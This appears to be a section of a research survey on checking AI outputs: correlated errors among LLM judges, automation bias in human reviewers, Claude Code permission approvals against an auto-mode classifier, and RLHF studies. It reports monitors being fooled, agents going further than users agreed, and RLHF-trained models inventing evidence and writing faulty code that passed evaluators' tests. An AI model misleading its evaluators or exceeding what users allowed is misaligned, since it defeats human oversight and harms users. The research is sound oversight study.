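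- **Word placement.** Given words must appear, sometimes in set positions or at the ends of sentences.
- **Sentence rules.** The text must have a set number of sentences and avoid certain words or keep each sentence within length limits.

After each draft, the checker reported every remaining violation. On a length task, for example, it gave the current and required word counts, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. The model could revise up to eight times, and a task counted as solved only if a single draft met all the rules. The table shows ten of the 19 models.

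| | Length | Word placement | Sentence rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.5% | 58.8% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
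| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.6% | 43.3% | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

With the loop, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about three of the 1,440 tasks and Claude Opus 5 about 15. Among the other models, size was a poor predictor of performance. Llama 3.1 8B did better on average than the 70-billion-parameter version and far better than Qwen3 32B.

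The value of further rounds also varied. This table shows the share of length tasks solved by each point.

| | First draft | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 71.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8% | 6.3% | 14.2% | 41.1% | 70.1% |
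| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |

Even the best models rarely hit the word count at first, so nearly all their success came from revision. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 29% of its failing drafts in the first round, 45% of the remainder in the second, 58% in the third and 75% in the fourth. Qwen3 14B fixed less than 5% in every round and less than 1% by the fifth. On the other two groups of tasks, most models made most of their progress early. The researchers continued 144 of the failed runs for up to 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded, ten of them by Llama 3.1 8B. An operator could therefore use the success rate in each round to decide when to stop revising.

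The gap in success rates between models came from how well they revised, not from the quality of their first drafts. The researchers tested this by giving different revisers identical first drafts for 240 of the length tasks. When revising drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM-4 itself 8.3%. When revising Llama's drafts, Llama succeeded 76.2% of the time, compared with 33.8% for Gemma 2 9B, 17.1% for Qwen3 14B and 12.9% for GLM-4.

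Models can fail to make a requested change even in a single revision. When Jiang, Liu and colleagues asked models to change the length of the same text by different amounts, Qwen3 32B sometimes removed too many words when asked to cut and added too few when asked to expand. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from cutting 10 words to adding 20.

Failed runs also tended to repeat earlier drafts. At least one draft was an exact copy of an earlier one in 84.8% of the failed runs on length, 78.7% on word placement and 90.2% on sentence rules. About half of the failed runs on length and word placement, and 71% of those on sentence rules, ended with three identical drafts in a row. Length runs with more repetition in the first four rounds were much less likely to succeed in the next four, even after adjusting for how far the draft was from its target.

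A model might copy old drafts because they are still in the conversation, so the researchers deleted the history from some stuck runs on the length tasks and kept only the task, the current draft and its fault report. The share of next drafts that were new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4. The final success rate rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and 5 points for GLM-4, to 8.3%. On the other groups of tasks, deleting the history sometimes made models repeat themselves more. Repetition is therefore a useful warning that a run is stuck, but preventing it doesn't fix the underlying weakness.

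### From word counts to harder work

Revision is unusually easy in these writing tasks because the fault report is complete and correct, it often states the size of the change needed, and the model needs no special knowledge to make that change. A failing software test shows that something is wrong, but often not where or why. The near-perfect results of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 therefore show that strong models can follow exact instructions through several rounds while still meeting earlier requirements, but not that they could repair a flawed proof after reading a vague objection. The checker also doesn't measure the quality of the writing, so a model could reach the word count by cutting an important point.

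The failures don't reliably predict performance on other tasks either. Models process text as tokens rather than words, so one that is bad at counting words may still be good at fixing bugs. Even within this experiment, Llama 3.1 70B did much better than Qwen3.7 Plus on length but much worse on word placement.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested revision on 1,000 harder problems in 11 fields, including mathematics and essays in law and the humanities. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against a checklist averaging about ten yes-or-no questions. Revision hardly helped when models had to find the faults themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gained 1.8 percentage points over five turns. When models were shown the checklist items they had failed, most large ones scored above 90%. Claude Opus 4.1 went from about 19% to 98.4%, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7 points.

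So strong models could act on specific criticism about much more than word counts, and their main difficulty was working out what to change. However, Lee and colleagues based most of the checklists on reference answers, so a failed item can reveal part of what the answer should contain. *Feedback Friction* withheld the final answer, which may be one reason its models fell further short on difficult mathematics.

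In practice, critics rarely provide feedback as good as a list of failed checklist items. On the university-level proofs that Kong and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 gave reasons that matched the experts' notes for only 55.1% of the invalid proofs. Even a reviser that could repair every correctly described fault would therefore receive a correct description for little more than half of the invalid proofs.

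## Errors that the generator and its critics share

A critic is useful only if it catches the errors that its generator makes. Suppose 100 of a generator's outputs are wrong, and its critic misses 10% of errors on a general test. About ten errors get through if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, but the critic might accept 60 if both models have learned the same misconceptions, even though its test score is unchanged. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring this overlap as the share of the generator's errors that the critic accepts.

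Shared errors are an obvious risk when the same model generates and checks answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models check answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself, even after adjusting for how lenient each checker was.

### Counting independent votes

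Developers often try to avoid one critic's blind spots by taking a majority vote among several. The benefit depends on the correlation between their errors, φ, which is 0 if two critics' errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same items. If two critics are each wrong on 30% of items, they are both wrong on 9% of items when φ = 0 and on about 17% when φ = 0.391.

A formula from survey statistics converts φ into a number of independent votes. If any two of *k* votes have correlation φ, their average varies $(1 + (k-1)\varphi)/k$ times as much as a single vote. An average of independent votes would vary equally little with

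$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

of them. For nine judges and φ = 0.391, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18 effective votes. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

| Judges | Effective votes, φ = 0.2 | Effective votes, φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 2.52 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 2.56 |

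### Nine judges compared with independent voting

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel had nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models classified pairs of sentences by whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items already had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

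Kohli also simulated the same judges voting independently, by estimating how often each judge gives each label, given the correct label and how much people disagreed about the item, and then drawing each vote separately. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real one. Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets: SNLI, a similar task; AlphaNLI, where judges choose the more plausible of two explanations; and RewardBench, where they choose the better of two responses.

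| | MNLI (main test) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. But finding the best judge requires labelled data, and the best judge differed between datasets. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The average judge was right only 67.5% of the time on MNLI, so a panel still helps an operator who doesn't know which model to trust.

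All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the rest, so unanimity is a useful signal for accepting an output. But independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous items, and these judges were wrong on 29 of the 319. The votes alone can't distinguish those 29 errors from the correct unanimous answers. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that agreement can't prove judges right, although disagreement about a question with one right answer proves that at least one of them is wrong.

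More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Weighting judges by their accuracy gained at most 0.2 points. The Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, closed about 11% of the gap to independent voting on AlphaNLI but did worse than a simple majority on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456. Using only the best judge from each company gave 1.93 effective votes, and the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies.

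Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since two thirds of the items came from the groups with medium or high human disagreement. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. That comparison favours people because the most common human label counts as the right answer, which limits how often people can be wrong together. Each of the four tasks has a small set of fixed answers, so φ could differ for critics of code or long reports.

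### Similar mistakes among more accurate models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Two accurate models often agree just because both are right, so the researchers counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on Hugging Face, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% of the time on Helm, where it would give 33%.

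More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On Helm, the researchers' regression predicts 60% agreement on errors for two models of average accuracy from different companies. This rises to 62% if the models have the same developer, or to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, a shared developer adds 6.6 points and a shared base architecture adds 7.6, while the same increase in accuracy adds 5.0. Some of the similarity among accurate models may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both give the correct answer are then counted as making the same error.

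The fact that two models come from different developers is only weak evidence that their errors are independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the same with rough numerical estimates. By measures that limit the influence of extreme items, two models' errors correlated at about 0.65, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

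Shared errors also distort the scores that judges give. Kim and colleagues had the best model from each company mark other models' answers by comparing them with its own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their answers right when they matched its own mistakes. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

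Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when judges read free-text answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the study adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

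*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Decision models that repeat the same errors

A judge with a different design might make different mistakes. JEV, the cheap first judge in the loop that escalates to GPT-6, returns probabilities without writing out its reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares JEV and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each judge made 5,003 judgments, applying written criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

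The researchers took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with rating scales, 84 in all, and checked how the three language models had rated the same texts. In 242 of 252 cases (96.0%), the models gave the same wrong rating as JEV. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be 50.3%, based on how often each model gives that wrong rating to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. This baseline is high because it includes shared habits, such as marking harshly. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of JEV's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

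A loop based on confidence never escalates the errors that the generator and its critics share. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such loops with the inexpensive models as the second judge, accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than the best single judge's, even with thresholds chosen using the correct ratings. Majority votes didn't significantly beat the most accurate judge either. The loops still saved money on most datasets.

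However, many of the confident errors may be matters of opinion. Several people had rated 72 of JEV's 84 confident errors, and they disagreed with each other on 62 of those. By contrast, the loop with GPT-6 corrected most of JEV's errors on JudgeBench's difficult problems. A second judge may be more useful when it can work out a definite answer than when it applies the same rating scale. Shared training data could explain some of the overlap in errors, since the Decider learned partly from labels written by another OpenAI model, but TypeSafe, JEV's developer, doesn't disclose its training data.

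### A limit on replacing true labels

An operator also needs to know how often the generator is wrong overall, such as when checking that a threshold still works. Expert labels are expensive, so the operator can have a judge label thousands of outputs and use a few expert labels to correct its bias. One method takes the judge's average verdict over the large sample and adds the average difference between expert labels and verdicts on the small one. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, but its precision depends on ρ, the correlation between verdicts and true labels.

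Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove how much this can save when each verdict is simply right or wrong. Even with unlimited free verdicts, no unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and labels can make each expert label worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the generator's answers, provided the verdicts are right at least half the time. A judge no better than the generator can therefore at most halve the number of expert labels.

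Suppose the generator gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge correctly classifies 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The judge then flags 90 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so half of its flags are false alarms. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels, ρ², is 0.39, so 610 expert labels with the judge estimate the generator's accuracy as precisely as 1,000 without it.

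Shared errors further reduce the number of labels a judge saves. Suppose the judge misses 60 of the 100 bad answers and flags 40 good ones. Its verdicts are still right 90% of the time, but ρ² falls to 0.155 and the operator needs 845 labels. A high agreement rate with experts therefore doesn't show that a judge is useful.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the saving was less than twofold except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem is about estimating an average, so it doesn't limit how many individual errors a critic can catch. It also allows larger savings when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the limit rises from two to four. But a fixed judge becomes less useful as generators improve. If the generator in the first example were right 95%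 of the time, the same judge would flag 45 bad answers and 95 good ones, so about two thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

### What makes critics more independent

Using a different model as the critic helps on some tasks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared a strong reviewer from another model family with the same model reviewing in a fresh session. The reviewer from the other family found more factual errors (58% against 48%) and more inconsistencies (53% against 37%). But on code it had lower precision (35.6% against 46.9%) and a lower combined score for precision and recall.

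*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that leading models with similar overall scores fail in different ways: some are too strict, and others overlook missing steps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which majority voting among three agent-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites an experiment in which the gain from combining models was less than half of what would be expected if their errors were independent.

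The second model may be more useful if it solves the problem itself instead of judging an existing answer. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) generated 12 answers to each problem with Qwen3-235B and compared ways of choosing among them. In the consensus method, Qwen and models from three other companies each solved the problem once without seeing the 12 answers, and their most common result determined which answer was chosen.

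| | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of Qwen's 12 answers | 36.7% | 65.4% | 33.3% | 43.8% |
| One model scores the 12 answers | 30.0% | 62.2% | 26.3% | 43.9% |
| Consensus of four models | 56.7% | 72.6% | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| At least one of the 12 was right | 56.7% | 79.1% | 53.0% | 48.9% |
| All four models gave the same wrong answer | 0% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 14.3% |

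According to Liu, the gain arises because independently trained models make less similar errors than repeated samples from one model do. Models that often fail on the same problems can still form a useful consensus if their wrong answers differ, a difference that φ does not measure. Wrong answers to an open-ended mathematics problem usually vary, so they rarely outvote the right one. When judges can only answer "accept" or "reject", there is only one wrong verdict, so judges who err on the same item always agree with each other.

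This makes independent solving a promising check for tasks with short answers that a program can compare. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 20-point gain represents six of them, and the GPQA scores are not far above chance.

Giving critics access to sources has clearer benefits. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small models on factual claims, some with an altered number, with and without a trusted passage about the subject. The main comparison used 214 altered claims that GPT-4o could detect. Without the passage, the error correlation was 0.386, and the models unanimously accepted 15.9% of these claims, about three times the share expected if their errors were independent. Escalating only the claims on which the models disagreed would have missed all of these unanimous errors. With the passage, the correlation fell to zero, and the models did not unanimously accept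 any of the altered claims. The majority also accepted all of the true claims, compared with 58% without the passage.

Those altered claims were easy to check because they directly contradicted the passage. Of 190 false scientific claims, the number accepted unanimously fell from ten to none, but the judges' errors were still correlated, at 0.108 with full abstracts and 0.247 with shorter extracts. When the evidence came from a simple keyword search, the majority still accepted only about 2% of false claims, down from 21%, but it accepted only about 30% of true claims, down from 60%. Sources can also make a judge miss other faults. The majority accepted about 14% of self-contradictory claims when it had a passage and about 1% when it didn't.

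Even when the same model writes and checks an output, tools can give it new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a model acting as a checker can look up one disputed fact, repeat one calculation or compare conflicting drafts, which it may not have done while writing. Running code also provides new evidence, as it did for OpenAI's code reviewer, but a test suite covers only some of the ways a program can fail.

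Critics that all rely on one source can fail together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study of monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling them used a source they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes had to block 7.4% to be equally safe.

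## What human reviewers catch and miss

A critic is most useful when its mistakes differ from the generator's. Human reviewers may lose some of this advantage because they usually see the model's output before forming their own view, so they can adopt its errors. They also become less attentive when almost everything they check turns out to be fine.

### Watching a system that usually works

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, traces the problem to a 1983 observation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automation leaves people with the work they are worst at, which is watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. When errors are rare, people check less and miss a larger share of them, which can cancel much of the benefit of a better model. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 20 get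 through. If a better model makes 20 errors but reviewers catch only 20% of them, 16 still get through.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

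A review article, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate in medicine. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
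|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. The gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions may partly reflect help from the right ones, in which case it overstates the harm from the wrong ones. A real product would probably make fewer errors than 12 in 40. Radiologists would then see fewer wrong suggestions but might trust the product more, so the net effect is unclear.

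Language models may make automation bias worse because they write fluently whether or not they are right, and people tend to believe text that is easy to read. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated model answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent text increases automation bias, so this is still a plausible guess.

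### Doctors checking a model's answers

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, and could then change their answers after seeing those of CORA, a language model system that searches medical sources and cites them. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

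The doctors also judged whether CORA's citations supported its answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. They reacted very differently to CORA's advice depending on that judgment.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong, CORA was right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
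| Doctor was right, CORA was wrong: doctor stood firm | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Citations that seem to support an answer may therefore make people accept it whether it is right or wrong. But the second row covers only 48 decisions, and the study can't rule out that doctors who already found an answer convincing judged its citations more generously.

In the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors reviewing its answers ended up with the right answer in 31 of those. CORA was right in the other 644, and the doctors ended up with a wrong answer in 67. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the doctors did. Most of that loss came from doctors who kept a wrong answer when CORA was right, so too little trust did more damage here than too much. Real patients may be harder for a model than exam questions, which would make the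 doctors' judgment more valuable.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists dropped a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in about 7% of 560 assessments. That is higher than the rate of about 2% in Chanda and colleagues' study when both are calculated over all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Time pressure didn't make the pathologists switch to wrong answers more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

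Doctors who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose version gave error-free advice. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

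There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier couldn't distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors didn't just copy the chatbot's text, but it doesn't show how many of its mistakes they noticed.

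### Approving commands one at a time

Reviewing a coding agent's actions is more repetitive. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and a long session can produce dozens of these requests. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

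In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a classifier that allows or blocks each action without asking the user.

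The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, which is enough to calculate how many commands both blocked and how many neither did.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

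Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. So this kind of human check added almost nothing to the classifier, even though a person and a classifier work very differently.

The testers' performance also fell during a session, from blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop may reflect fatigue, but some of it may come from a different mix of testers, because people who approve everything quickly also get through more requests. Under the escalation rule, even when an output is certainly wrong, a reviewer who catches 5% of errors is worth consulting only if the review costs less than a twentieth of the harm.

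The experiment shows that people can miss an obvious danger when it arrives among many routine requests, but it is a less reliable estimate of how often developers do so at work. The testers were not risking their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully. But many real users have stopped reading the requests altogether. About 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

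The classifier's 89% may also overstate how well it works in real use, because a dangerous command inserted into a session is probably easier to recognise than one that grows out of the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

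A classifier could reach 100% by blocking everything, so its false alarms matter too. The earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to allow a risky step.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode causes harm overall.

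Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment, which measured quick approvals rather than careful review.

### Asking a better question

Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so the form of the request seems to matter. Users see a plan before the work starts, in ordinary language, and it concerns something they have an opinion on. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error. A fair comparison would measure how often users catch the same harmful step in a plan and in a command request.

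Many approval requests also give people too little information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and finds that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Some cases involved both problems. The command "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

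*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways to reduce the burden of approving an agent's actions. One is to run the agent in a sandbox, where it can act freely but can't reach anything outside. Anthropic reports that this cut the number of permission requests in Claude Code by 84%, although it only works if someone has set the boundaries correctly. Another is to have people approve a whole plan instead of each step, as with the coding agent Devin.

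A third approach limits what a hasty approval can do. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system called ConLeash with 16 people. Before the test, three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" to make the requests go away. In an ordinary system, that button gives the agent unrestricted use of a tool. ConLeash limits that use to a boundary, such as one folder or email addresses at one company. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with the ordinary system. The study is small, but the approach is sensible because it doesn't depend on people reading every request.

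Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but still did more than anyone had asked. An agent can likewise go beyond a plan that a user has approved. It may therefore work best for people to decide whether the plan is right and for an automated check to compare each step with it.

### Twice as much code and no more reverts

The best available study of one software company found no sudden decline in software quality as AI wrote more of the code, even though tired reviewers miss so much. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 code changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI.

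| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The company reached its goal after ten months, and by then AI had written about 90% of the changes. Each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

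Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier faulty change, fell slightly as a share of all changes. They also didn't rise as a share of a developer's own changes after the developer started using AI. Developers also didn't open bug fixes unusually often in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes went in.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. Automated review may have caught the faults that people used to catch. Or many of the earlier human reviews, especially the approvals without comment, may have caught few serious faults, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

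Reverts also miss many kinds of damage. Someone has to notice a fault before they can undo the change that caused it, and fewer people were reading the code. With an AI tool, writing a fix may also be quicker than undoing the change. Bug fixes per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They had no data on production incidents, undiscovered defects or how hard the code will be to maintain, which can take years to become clear.

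Reverts made up no larger a share of changes, but the number per developer rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level, so there were more faulty changes to deal with. This company also paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new code projects, where AI helped most, so other companies may get worse results.

Human reviewers elsewhere also seem to be giving code less attention. Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines on changes with visible AI use as they had in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Some of this decline comes from longer changes, since the same number of comments spread over more lines gives a lower rate. Even so, people are discussing a smaller share of the code.

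### Training on human approval

Weak human review can also affect the generator through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns from human ratings and then scores the outputs of the model being trained, as in CriticGPT's training. Saunders and colleagues warned that training on such ratings can favour answers that merely look good.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and 35 human evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

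Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after the models were trained, but the answers were hardly more correct. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model trained for that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. On programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models invented supporting evidence, or wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tried.

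Many researchers took this as proof that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The software had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't work out the answer to about 87% of the questions, and the reward model never received the story. As a result, the generator couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only score arguments on whether they sounded good.

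The researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using a newer generator and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer generator but shortened the stories again, accuracy was barely better than guessing. So when the generator has enough information and the reward model can check its answers, correct answers may be an easier way to earn approval.

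In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen's team replies that shortened inputs are common outside the largest laboratories. The team also argues that a reward model without access to the story is realistic, because real raters have no time to check long documents. The second argument is partly convincing, since raters who can't check an answer have to judge it by how it sounds. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning these limits.

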